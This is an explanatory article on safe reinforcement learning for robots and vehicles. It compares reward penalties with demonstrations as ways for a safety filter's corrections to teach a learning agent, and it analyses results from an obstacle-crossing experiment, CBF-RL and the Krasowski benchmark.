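# Teaching a reinforcement learning agent to act safely: penalties compared with demonstrations

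## How a safe controller can teach a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher over time. Engineers apply the method to games, robots, vehicles and power grids. The agent's errors make the method difficult to use outside games and simulators. Training a drone this way can take thousands of collisions, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) noted in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, and a real drone would not survive that many.

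One remedy is to pair the agent with a second controller that already has a way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. This controller may be a program that uses a physical model of the machine, or a person with a remote control. Its first job is to stop dangerous actions before they take effect, but each intervention also produces information the agent could learn from. The designer can pass this information on as a penalty, by lowering the agent's reward when it departs from the safe action, or as a demonstration, by adding the safe action to the training data. Experiments have given conflicting results about which works better, partly because each term covers several different procedures.

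### States, rewards, policies and critics

At each step the agent observes a state, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*. The environment returns a reward, *r*, and moves to the next state, *s′*. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes simulated drone flights in which the state holds the drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation rates, and the action is the thrust of its four rotors. The reward is exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should be following. A drone at that point earns 1 per step, a drone half a metre away earns about 0.61, and a drone one metre away about 0.14.

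The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The return is written *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The policy is the learned rule that maps a state to an action. In these experiments it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The critic is a second network whose output, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the future reward that follows action *a* in state *s*.

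Both networks learn from stored records of the form (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*). The algorithm trains the critic by reducing the squared difference between its current estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and a target, *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the policy's choice in the next state. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. For a policy that outputs one definite action, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the direction of that shift as the slope of *Q* with respect to the action times the slope of the action with respect to θ. So if nothing else enters the update, the policy can learn about safety only through the slope of the critic.

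Algorithms differ in which records they can use. An on-policy algorithm needs records of actions that the current policy chose, and discards them after updating. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, whether they came from an older version of the policy or from another controller altogether. Three algorithms recur in the experiments on safe learning:

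- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy. Its critic scores states instead of actions, and the algorithm credits each action with how much better events turned out than the critic had estimated.
- Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is off-policy. Its policy outputs one definite action per state, and it trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, which guards against overrating an action.
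- Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy, but its policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution broad.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a component that checks each proposed action, meaning the action the policy outputs, and changes it when it is unsafe. For continuous actions such as thrust or steering, a common design is projection: the filter executes the safe action closest to the proposal. If *A*(*s*) is the set of safe actions in state *s*, the safe action *ā* is the solution of a least-squares problem:

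*ā* = the *x* in *A*(*s*) that minimises ½‖*x* − *a*‖²

Suppose the action is a single number, such as forward acceleration, and every action up to 1 is safe in the current state. If the policy proposes 3, the filter executes 1, the closest safe action. The correction is the difference between the proposed action and the safe one, which is 2. The filter would execute a proposal of 0.4 unchanged.

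The hard part is determining *A*(*s*). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 47 methods with hard guarantees, describes two prominent approaches for projection. A control barrier function gives each state a safety margin, and the filter allows only actions that keep the margin from shrinking too fast as it nears zero. Model predictive control simulates the system a fixed number of steps ahead, and the filter allows an action only if some sequence starting with it meets every constraint and brings the system to a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. Both require a model of how the system moves.

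Some filters replace any unsafe action with a fallback, such as braking, instead of projecting it. The fallback may be far from the action the policy proposed. Part of the filter can also be learned. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second policy learns where to place a dividing plane through the space of actions and is rewarded for restricting the first policy as little as possible.

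The simplest way to train behind a filter is to leave the learning algorithm alone. The plain record of the example is then

(*s*, 3, *r*, *s′*)

where *r* and *s′* are the reward and next state that followed from executing 1. The record pairs the agent's proposal with the consequences of a different action. This is consistent if one treats the filter as part of the environment: in that world, proposing 3 simply has the effect that 1 has. Proposing 5 has the same effect too, a coincidence known as action aliasing that causes much of the trouble with learning behind projection filters.

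*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the plain record is enough in the long run. The theorem assumes that every training episode starts inside the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, and that the filter is perfect, meaning it intervenes only when an action would take the system out of that set. Under these assumptions, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, even if the agent has no information about the filter. The learned policy, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a constraint.

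That result leaves two gaps that a teacher could fill. First, it describes the end of training but not the speed of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to later work. Second, it covers only the policy and filter together. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) objects that a filter which overrides unsafe actions also keeps the policy from learning to avoid them by itself, so the policy may be dangerous without the filter. Even with the filter in place, a policy that doesn't account for it can push against the same limit repeatedly, causing jerky motion that control engineers call chattering.

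### Three kinds of penalty

A violation penalty subtracts a fixed amount β when the system actually breaks a safety constraint. If *v* is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, the agent trains on

*r* − β*v*

This penalty needs no filter, only a way to detect violations, and it is the oldest and most common of the three. Its drawback is that an acceleration that makes a crash unavoidable may come many steps before the crash, so the critic has to propagate the penalty back to that action. The agent also can't learn from the penalty unless violations occur. Behind a filter that never fails, *v* is always 0 and the penalty has no effect.

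A correction penalty subtracts reward when the filter changes an action. The usual version grows with the square of the correction:

*r* − *w*‖*a* − *ā*‖²

where the designer chooses the weight *w*. In the example the correction is 2, its square is 4, and the record becomes

(*s*, 3, *r* − 4*w*, *s′*)

The proposal, next state and task reward are the same as in the plain record. Only the score differs, and it drops on the step where the agent made the unsafe proposal, before any harm occurs. The weight determines whether the penalty outweighs the task reward. If the task reward is 1 and the unweighted penalty is 4, a weight of 0.1 gives the step a score of 0.6, while a weight of 1 gives it −3.

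Designers also use constant and squared penalties. A constant penalty is the same for any correction, so a proposal of 1.1 is penalized as much as a proposal of 3. A squared penalty is 0.01*w* for the first and 4*w* for the second, which separates near misses from wild proposals but barely penalizes small excesses. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that the squared version gave the best results among those they tried. *Learn With Imagination* objects to all penalties based on the size of the correction, because the distance between two actions may be a poor measure of danger. The same change in steering angle can be trivial at walking speed and dangerous on a motorway. Penalties also only discourage proposals that need correction, so a policy may keep making them if the task reward is large enough.

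An intervention penalty subtracts reward when a human or a backup controller takes over. Wang and colleagues write it as

*r* − *bg*

where *g* is 1 while the expert has control and 0 otherwise. In their simulated drone flights *b* was 5. The expert prevented nearly all collisions, and they dropped from the training data the few episodes in which one occurred, so the agent could learn to avoid obstacles only by learning to avoid takeovers. The policy update skips the steps on which the expert is in control, since the policy did not choose those actions. The estimate of future reward still runs through them, however, and so the cost of a takeover lowers the score of the agent's own earlier actions.

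Later designs apply the penalty to different steps. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalizes only the first step of a takeover, on the grounds that the human causes the states after it and those states are not bad in themselves. With *b* at 5 and no discounting, the total penalty for a ten-step takeover would be 50 under the rule of Wang and colleagues and 5 under this one. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalizes the steps before the takeover, when the agent was still acting. The penalty is largest for the last step before the takeover and gets progressively smaller for earlier steps, because it is less certain that they contributed. It applies only to the first few takeovers of an episode, so that frequent interruptions do not outweigh the reward for success.

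What an experiment on "penalties" can show depends on which kind it uses. A violation penalty measures harm that has happened. A correction penalty measures the difference between the action the agent proposed and the one the filter allowed. An intervention penalty measures a supervisor's decision to step in, which a cautious supervisor may do when nothing is wrong.

### Two uses of a demonstration

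A demonstration is a state paired with an action that a safe controller, filter or human chose there. Every correction supplies one without extra work. For example, if the filter chose action 1 in state *s*, the demonstration is the pair (*s*, 1).

The first use is to store the safe action as experience. The record becomes

(*s*, 1, *r*, *s′*)

which is an accurate account of what happened, since the environment really did receive 1. The policy did not choose that action, so the record suits off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC. For PPO and other on-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues keep the proposed action in the record. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, store the agent's own actions in one memory and the filter's actions in another, and draw from the two in a fixed ratio at every update.

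Storing the safe action improves the critic's estimate of the value of 1, but it does not train the policy to imitate that action. The policy moves towards 1 only if the critic comes to score actions in that direction more highly than the policy's current output. The record contains no information about how bad the proposed action of 3 was. If 1 was safe but useless for the task, the critic can learn this and the policy can settle on a different action.

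The second use is a copying loss, a training term that pulls the policy's output directly towards the demonstrated action. Write μ(*s*) for the action the policy outputs. The squared form is

*L* = (μ(*s*) − 1)²

At an output of 3, the loss is 4. Its derivative with respect to the output, 2(μ(*s*) − 1), is also 4. Because the derivative is positive, lowering the output lowers the loss. Gradient descent on the output itself, with a step size of 0.1, would move it from 3 to 2.6 and then to 2.28, shrinking the gap to 1 by a fifth each time. In practice the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ, so the derivative it uses is 2(μ(*s*) − 1) times the slope of μ with respect to θ. Changing the parameters also shifts the outputs in similar states, whether or not 1 would be the right action there.

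That loss doesn't include reward, so it pulls the agent just as strongly towards a harmless action as towards an excellent one. Training on a copying loss alone is called behaviour cloning. Wang and colleagues instead add the loss to reinforcement learning, with a weight α, and apply it only on takeover steps. They do this because the agent learns from the intervention penalty to avoid dangerous situations, but not what to do in them, since the policy update skips the takeover steps.

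The example also allows a comparison of the correction penalty and the copying loss at this single step, ignoring later ones. The penalty adds −*w*(*a* − 1)² to the score of any proposal above 1, and the slope of that term at 3 is −4*w*. The copying loss with weight α pushes on the output with a force of −4α. Both push the output down, and equally hard if the weights are equal. But the copying loss has its full effect at the first update, while the penalty has to pass through the critic. A single record at 3 gives the critic the score at that point but not the slope. The critic needs records of other proposals, or a good guess from similar states, before it can indicate that 2 would be penalized less than 3. The penalty has the advantage that the critic adds up future penalties as well as the present one.

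### Four outcomes to keep apart

A claim that one teaching method is "better" can rest on any of four measurements, and a method can improve one without changing the others.

Safety during training is the number of violations that occur while the agent learns. It depends heavily on the filter and may be a poor measure of how safe the policy is. Oh and colleagues trained SAC on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling at speed inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated the car's future before allowing each action, and no violations occurred in any of five runs on either task. Another filter, which took less computation and relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with no filter. The filters reduced violations in both cases, and the agent learned nothing from penalties or demonstrations.

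An experimenter can test a trained policy's safety with the filter or supervisor still in place or with the policy acting alone, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran both tests, one with the expert absent and one with the expert ready to take over. Oh and colleagues keep the filter permanently, so their violation counts do not show how the policy would drive without it. Any safety figure should be reported with the agent's return. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the intervention penalty on a simulated running robot, larger penalties made the deployed policy safer but lowered its return.

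Sample efficiency concerns how many interactions with the environment the agent needs. Chen and Liu define it as the smallest amount of training data that brings the policy's reward up to a set threshold. The threshold has to be the same for every method, or the comparison is misleading. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter and safe starting positions reached 80% of their own final return ten times faster than an agent with standard training, but reached a fixed return of 200 only 2.5 times faster. Fewer interactions don't necessarily mean less training time, because each simulated training step took five times as long when a filter, a correction penalty and safe starts were all in use. How much a filter saves also depends on the task. Oh and colleagues found that the stricter filter sped up learning a good deal on the circling task, where trying to go fast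 takes the agent straight towards the wall. It made less difference on the goal task, where a direct route is often safe anyway.

Training also starts from random network parameters and includes random exploration, so two runs of the same method can produce very different results. Variation between runs is the closest thing to a measure of reliability, but averages hide it. If four runs reach a return of 200 and a fifth learns nothing, the mean is 160, which no run achieved. The samples are small. Oh and colleagues and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use five runs per method, Markgraf and colleagues use seven, and Chen and Liu use ten. Markgraf and colleagues report the mean of the middle half of their results with a confidence interval. This keeps one unusual run from distorting the average, but it also means that one failed run in seven would hardly change it, so a reader who cares about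 reliability needs to check the interval or the separate runs.

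## Crossing among fifty moving obstacles

Chen and Liu tested a correction penalty and stored demonstrations on one task, with the same filter and learning algorithm. With the filter alone, the agent needed an average of 254 training episodes to reach a set level of performance. Adding demonstrations cut the average to 26, while adding the penalty raised it to 331. The study provides much stronger evidence that demonstrations help than that the penalty hurts, and it doesn't establish why one worked better than the other. Chen and Liu finished the study in 2021, though the preprint has a later date.

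### The task and the learning algorithm

A vehicle starts at the bottom of a flat field and has to reach a strip along the top. Fifty obstacles move in between, each with random acceleration, and they start from new positions in every episode. The action is the vehicle's acceleration along the two axes of the field. The policy receives only the state of the vehicle and of the closest obstacle, but the filter checks every obstacle.

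The reward is sparse. It is positive when the vehicle reaches the strip, negative when it hits an obstacle, and zero on every other step, so an episode that runs out of time without either event gets a total reward of 0. Chen and Liu do not state the amounts, but their average results fit 2,000 for a crossing and −500 for a collision. With the filter alone, for example, the vehicle crossed in 50.2% of episodes and collided in 0.8%, which gives 0.502 × 2,000 − 0.008 × 500 = 1,000, the average reward they report.

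The learning algorithm was TD3. On its own it crossed in only 2% of episodes and collided in 31.7%. After repeated collisions the policy settled on staying at the bottom of the field, where the obstacles can't go. The inferred payoffs suggest why. If an attempt to cross succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a collision, it earns on average

2,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*)

This exceeds the 0 for staying put only if *p* is above 0.2, but TD3 crossed about once for every 16 collisions. The collision term is a violation penalty, and it led the agent to avoid collisions by giving up the task.

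In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) analysed a similar trap in the algorithm that TD3 extends. They used a very simple control problem to show that learning with sparse rewards can get stuck at a poor solution. Their explanation covers environments without randomness, so it applies only loosely to randomly moving obstacles.

### The safe set algorithm

The filter in this experiment was the safe set algorithm, which measures danger with a number called the safety index. A simple index would be *d*ₘᵢₙ² − *d*², where *d* is the distance to an obstacle and *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance the designer accepts. It is positive when the vehicle is too close. But acceleration changes the vehicle's velocity first and its position only later, so the action has no immediate effect on this index. Chen and Liu therefore add a term for speed:

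φ = *d*ₘᵢₙ² − *d*² − *kḋ*

Here *ḋ* is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the vehicle and obstacle are approaching each other, and *k* is a positive constant. Suppose *d*ₘᵢₙ is 2, *k* is 4 and the obstacle is 3 away. If the gap is closing at a speed of 2, φ is 4 − 9 + 8 = 3, and the filter acts even though the vehicle is not yet too close. If the gap is widening at the same speed, φ is 4 − 9 − 8 = −13, and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

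Whenever φ is zero or more, the filter requires it to fall at a minimum rate:

φ̇ ≤ −ηφ

The positive constant η sets how quickly the danger has to subside. Because φ̇ depends linearly on the acceleration, the accelerations that meet this condition lie on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible accelerations. The filter sets one such condition for each dangerous obstacle, adds the vehicle's limits on speed and acceleration, and finds the allowed acceleration closest to the proposed one. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. When only one obstacle's condition affects the result, the filter changes only the part of the proposed acceleration at right angles to the line. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) derives this property for several filters of this type.

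Wei and Liu also found that the safe set algorithm intervenes less often than a control barrier function but more sharply, since it leaves every proposed action unchanged while φ is negative. This matters for a squared penalty, which is 16 for one correction of size 4 but totals only 4 for four corrections of size 1. When Chen and Liu gave a barrier function the same safety index, the vehicle crossed 52.8% of the time, about as often as with the safe set algorithm, and collided slightly more often (1.8%). They attribute the extra collisions to the barrier function, which also imposes conditions for obstacles that pose no danger and can leave too little room to avoid the dangerous ones.

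The index guarantees safety against one moving obstacle but not several at once. In one collision that Chen and Liu illustrate, four obstacles approached from three directions and no acceleration met all the conditions. The filter reduced collisions from 31.7% of episodes to 0.8%.

### How the agent learned from corrections

In the runs with the filter alone, the agent stored plain records of its own proposals. The demonstration runs added the second memory, for the filter's actions, and TD3 trained on samples from both memories in a fixed ratio. Chen and Liu describe this as learning directly from the filter, but they do not describe a copying loss, so the demonstrations were used as stored experience.

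The penalty runs used the squared correction penalty with a weight of 1, the only version Chen and Liu report. They took the idea from work by Saunders and colleagues on human intervention.

Three other changes to the filtered runs serve as comparisons. The first is random network distillation, a novelty bonus. One network has fixed random parameters, and a second learns to predict its output. The algorithm adds the prediction error to the reward, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states, where the error is largest. The second change is parameter noise, which randomly alters the policy network at the start of each episode. The third is an adapted filter that predicts where nearby obstacles are going and steers its corrections towards the clearest direction.

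Chen and Liu repeated each kind of training ten times. To measure crossings and collisions, they trained for 50 episodes. To measure learning speed, they trained until the average reward over the last 20 episodes reached 1,900. With the inferred payoffs, reaching that average requires at least 19 crossings in 20 episodes and no collisions. They counted a run that had not met the threshold after 1,000 episodes as taking 1,000 episodes.

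| Training method | Crossed | Ran out of time | Collided | Episodes to threshold | Steps to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 without a filter | 2% | 66.3% | 31.7% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Filter alone | 50.2% | 49% | 0.8% | 254 | 240,000 |
| Filter and demonstrations | 89.8% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 26 | 8,464 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 43.8% | 55.2% | 1.0% | 331 | 320,000 |
| Filter and novelty bonus | 71.4% | 27.2% | 1.4% | 23 | 6,183 |
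| Filter and parameter noise | 40.4% | 58.3% | 1.3% | 251 | 240,000 |
| Adapted filter | 68.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 245 | 230,000 |

Chen and Liu also tried constrained policy optimization, which is designed to maximise reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit. Without a filter, the vehicle collided in 85.8% of episodes and crossed in 7.4%. Chen and Liu point out that the algorithm relies on trial and error and satisfies its limit only by the end of training. Fifty episodes is little training for such an algorithm, so the collision rate reflects the danger of learning without a filter more than the quality of the final policy.

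### How much could be chance

Each method had ten runs of 50 episodes, or 500 episodes in total, so the collision rates of 0.8% and 1.0% correspond to four and five collisions. This is no evidence of a difference in safety. The vehicle crossed 251 times with the filter alone and 219 times with the penalty. A single run in which the vehicle stalled in every episode could account for that gap of 32. With demonstrations, the vehicle crossed 449 times, 198 more than with the filter alone, which is about the number of episodes in four runs.

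The training times also limit how many runs could have failed to meet the threshold, since a run that never meets it counts as 1,000 episodes. The ten demonstration runs averaged 26 episodes, or 260 in total, so all of them met it. The ten runs with the filter alone total 2,540 episodes, so at most two failed, and the ten with the penalty total 3,310, so at most three failed. One additional failed run could explain the penalty's entire disadvantage of 770 episodes, because a run that fails instead of succeeding in 30 episodes adds 970 to the total.

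This is an inference, because the published tables give averages, not individual runs. One combination that fits is two stuck runs with the filter alone and three with the penalty, though others fit too. In that case, the remaining runs averaged about 68 episodes with the filter alone and 44 with the penalty, so the penalty would have sped up the runs that didn't get stuck. The parameter noise results are another reason for caution, because agents trained with it crossed less often than the penalized agents in the first 50 episodes but met the threshold sooner.

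### One number or a target

Chen and Liu say the penalty did poorly because learning safe control from it is too hard for the agent. A geometric argument supports this explanation. Suppose the filter allows only actions whose first component is at most 1. The policy proposes (3, 0), the filter executes (1, 0), and the squared penalty is 4. From the penalty alone, the safe action could be anywhere on a circle of radius 2 around the proposal, including (5, 0) and (3, 2). A demonstration gives the agent (1, 0) directly. With one action component, a penalty of 4 would leave two candidates, 1 and 5, and with three components it would leave the surface of a sphere.

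The ambiguity disappears when the critic has several penalties from the same state. A proposal of (3, 1) also receives a penalty of 4, which indicates that the second component doesn't matter. A proposal of (2.5, 0) receives a penalty of 2.25, so lowering the first component helps. The critic could estimate the slope of the penalty from these three records, and following it downwards leads straight from (3, 0) to the safe action.

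Such a set of records is unlikely in this task because fifty moving obstacles almost never return to the same arrangement. The critic therefore has to combine penalties from states that are merely similar. Its input also omits every obstacle except the closest, so two situations can have the same input but need different corrections. Suppose the filter changes the first component from 3 to 1 in half of these situations and from 3 to 5 in the other half, depending on the missing obstacles. The average penalty then has zero slope at 3, so it doesn't indicate which way the policy should move.

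Demonstrations don't solve that problem. A copying loss would pull the policy towards the average of 1 and 5, which is the unsafe 3 it started from. Chen and Liu used no copying loss, so their agent never received the safe action as a target. Instead, it received another record for training the critic, almost always with a task reward of 0.

The argument about targets applies better to methods that train the policy directly on the safe action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this for groups of agents. It uses a copying loss that pulls the policy towards the actions the filter executed, with more weight on actions that earned more reward than expected and extra weight on steps where the filter intervened. This differs considerably from adding a second memory to TD3.

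### Other reasons for the faster learning

The demonstration runs differed from the runs with the filter alone in at least two other ways, the first being the accuracy of the records. When the filter changes a proposed action, the plain record keeps the proposal, but the next state comes from the action that was executed. Chen and Liu list this mismatch as the first of two reasons why demonstrations succeeded. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained on executed actions estimates their value under the filtered policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, also recommends training the critic on the executed action. This advice is compatible with the proof by Oh and colleagues that the plain record works in the long run, because that proof doesn't establish how long learning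 takes.

It isn't clear whether the penalty runs had the mismatch. The instructions for the code that Chen and Liu released as *Safe and Sample efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Uncertain Environments* list switches for the exploration methods, the adapted filter and the demonstration memory, but none for the penalty. Neither the instructions nor the paper specifies which action the penalized records contained. If they contained the proposed action, as in the default set-up, the experiment compared accurate records without a penalty to mismatched records with one. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of the mismatch would require runs that differ only in which action is recorded.

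The other difference is how often the agent trained on each record. If the filter changed the action on 5% of steps and half of every training batch came from the demonstration memory, each demonstration would appear 19 times as often as an ordinary record. Corrections happen when the vehicle is among the obstacles, so the fixed ratio may keep the agent training on attempts to cross, even after many episodes in a row spent at the bottom. Chen and Liu did not test this separately.

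The results with the novelty bonus are further evidence against the idea that the agent mainly needed information about safe actions. With the filter, an agent given the bonus met the threshold in 23 episodes and 6,183 steps, slightly faster than with demonstrations, although the bonus contains no information about the filter's choices. Without the filter, the agent collided in 47.8% of episodes and crossed in only 5.2%. The filter apparently made it safe to explore, and the bonus gave the agent a reason to leave the bottom of the field.

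Both results are also close to the fastest possible. The threshold depends on an average over 20 episodes, so a run presumably can't meet it before episode 20. An agent that meets it at episode 23 or 26 was crossing almost every time after the first few attempts. That is very little practice in avoiding fifty obstacles, so the policy may have learned mainly to accelerate towards the top while the filter did most of the avoiding. Chen and Liu report no test with the filter switched off, so their results can't show how much the policy learned about safety.

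The bonus was less successful by another measure. Over 50 episodes, its agents crossed 71.4% of the time, compared with 89.8% for demonstrations. An agent that crosses 19 times in 20 by episode 23 would have to get much worse afterwards to average 71.4%. Either the agents did get worse, or the two measures come from separate sets of runs that had different results.

### Why a penalty might keep the vehicle at the start

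If the penalty did slow learning, it may have done so by giving the agent a reason to stay put, which is a simpler explanation than the difficulty of finding the safe action. Before the vehicle has ever crossed, an attempt with the filter active usually earns a task reward of 0, the same as staying put. But each correction incurs a penalty, and a vehicle waiting at the bottom, out of the obstacles' reach, needs few corrections or none. The agent could also avoid the penalty by crossing without corrections, but it hasn't yet learned how.

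The results are consistent with that account. Compared with the filter alone, the penalty runs had 32 fewer crossings, 31 more episodes that ran out of time and one more collision, so nearly all the additional failures were stalls. But the gap is small enough that one unlucky run could also have caused it.

If this account is right, the size of the penalty matters a great deal, and Chen and Liu tried only one penalty weight. A correction of size 2 on each of 500 steps would add a penalty of 2,000, equal to the reward for a crossing. Corrections a tenth as large would add only 20. Expressing the same accelerations in units half as large would quadruple the penalty. A result for one weight on one task can't establish that correction penalties in general are too hard to learn from.

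### Later navigation experiments

*Learn With Imagination*, a 2023 paper from Liu's laboratory, introduced a later method that kept a numerical cost but changed what it measures. A simulator computes the safety index that the proposed action would have produced, and the cost is that index minus the one that follows the safe action. The method limits the largest such cost along each trajectory, whereas Chen and Liu subtracted theirs from the reward. In a test with a simple robot and four hazards, this cost led to a lower rate of violations than one based on the size of the correction. Since both costs give the agent one number per step, what that number measures must also matter.

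Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, obtained a much better result with a penalty on a task similar to the crossing. They used PPO to train a simulated robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. One part of their penalty grows with how far the proposed action breaks the filter's safety condition, and the other grows with the correction, up to a limit. They tested the policies in over 1,000 random layouts.

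| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty alone | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Adding the penalty to filtered training made almost no difference with the filter on, but raised success from 38.7% to 92.7% with the filter off. Chen and Liu measured performance only with the filter on, so they would have missed such a benefit. The figures from Yang and colleagues cover many layouts but don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

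The reward may also explain why this penalty did not keep the robot at the start. Yang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 100, which can easily outweigh the 20 per step that the robot earns for moving towards the goal at full speed. But the robot earns reward as soon as it moves in the right direction, and it loses 10 if it runs out of time. It can therefore learn, long before it first reaches the goal, that moving safely is better than standing still. The vehicle in the crossing task, by contrast, earns nothing for progress until it has crossed the whole field.

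## Four ways to record a corrected action

In 2023 Krasowski and colleagues published a broader comparison than the obstacle-crossing experiment, covering two tasks, five learning algorithms and several safety filters. They trained agents using four ways of recording a corrected action. Subtracting a penalty whenever the filter changed an action gave the best results on average, whereas Chen and Liu's penalty had appeared to slow learning.

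In the detailed results, most of the penalty's advantage came from PPO, which is on-policy and did badly when it learned from safe actions. With the off-policy algorithms and a projection filter, the penalty and the safe action worked equally well.

### Two balancing tasks

In the pendulum task, the agent applies a torque to keep a rod upright. In the quadrotor task, a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point while random disturbances push it. The drone's state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions, its tilt and its rate of tilt. The agent controls the drone's thrust and tilt. Krasowski and colleagues treat the quadrotor as the main test because differences between methods are clearer there.

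Both tasks have a dense reward, meaning the agent gets informative feedback on every step. For the quadrotor, the reward is roughly exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between the current and target states, with a small deduction for large actions. The published averages range from −0.90 to −0.05, where closer to zero is better. These negative values would fit the formula with 1 subtracted.

For each task, the researchers computed a set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe despite the disturbances. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to on the next step is in that set. All the filters used the same set, so they differed only in how they handled unsafe actions.

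The algorithms were TD3, SAC, PPO and the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN is an off-policy algorithm with no policy network. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, taking the one with the highest estimate from its critic. PPO was used in two versions, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list. Each combination had ten training runs, of 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

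### What each record contains

In the earlier example, where the agent proposes 3 and the filter executes 1, the largest safe action, the four options are:

| Record | What the algorithm stores |
|---|---|
| Plain | (*s*, 3, *r*, *s′*) |
| Penalized | (*s*, 3, *r* − *c*, *s′*) |
| Safe-action | (*s*, 1, *r*, *s′*) |
| Combined | (*s*, 3, *r* − *c*, *s′*) and (*s*, 1, *r*, *s′*) |

The correction penalty *c* was constant, but Krasowski and colleagues do not report its size. They trace the combined record to earlier work by Alshiekh and colleagues.

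An off-policy algorithm can use all four, but they leave out different information that the critic needs. Because of action aliasing, the policy doesn't learn to prefer 1 to 3 from plain records. Safe-action records contain nothing about 3. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) points out that the value of an unsafe action is then undefined. The policy update still uses the critic's slope at the proposed action, and the critic must extrapolate that slope from safe actions.

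The combined record fills both gaps. Its two entries have the same task reward and next state, so their values differ by exactly *c*. The critic can therefore learn that the value falls by *c* between 1 and 3.

The gaps may matter less in practice. Kasaura and colleagues trained TD3 and SAC on simulated robots with limits on the allowed actions, and found that plain records did about as well as specialised methods. They note that plain records may need a penalty on some tasks.

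### Why a safe action can mislead PPO

PPO makes a recorded action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The calculation assumes that the policy drew the action itself, which isn't true of a safe-action record.

Suppose the policy draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About 98% of its proposals are above 1, and the filter turns all of those into 1. Let *A* be the advantage of executing 1, meaning how much better the result was than expected. At the start of an update, a recorded action *x* pushes the mean by an amount proportional to

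(*x* − 3)*A*

With plain records, *x* is the proposal. Proposals above and below 3 push in opposite directions, so the pushes almost cancel and average about 0.05*A*. This is correct because a small shift in the mean would hardly change which action the filter executes. With safe-action records, *x* is always 1 and every push is −2*A*. The average over all proposals is about −1.95*A*, some 36 times as large and opposite in sign.

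If *A* is positive, the error helps because it moves the mean down towards the safe action. If *A* is negative, the mean moves up, further into the unsafe range. The filter will still execute 1, so this change doesn't avoid the worse-than-expected result. Negative advantages are common because PPO compares each result with the critic's estimate.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) had already shown, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, that policy gradient methods need corrections to remain unbiased when a projection filter changes their actions. They also showed that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN, but that a simple alternative solves the problem. Krasowski and colleagues take this to mean that Q-learning needs no change if it uses plain records.

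### Replacement, projection and masking

The benchmark also compared projection with replacement and masking. Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes either a random safe action or one chosen by a backup controller. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions. When the actions form a list, masking removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescaled the policy's output. If the full range is −3 to 3 and the safe range is −1 to 1, an output of 3 becomes 1 and an output of 1.5 becomes 0.5. Their formula requires the two ranges to have the same centre.

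Random replacement had the best average reward on the quadrotor and needed far fewer corrections than projection. This may be partly because it discourages unsafe proposals even without a penalty. Suppose the safe range is −1 to 1 and the value of executing *x* is *x*. Projection turns a proposal of 3 into 1, the best safe action, so the agent loses nothing by proposing 3. Random replacement replaces the 3 with a random safe action, worth 0 on average, so the agent would do better by proposing 1. It can learn this from plain records.

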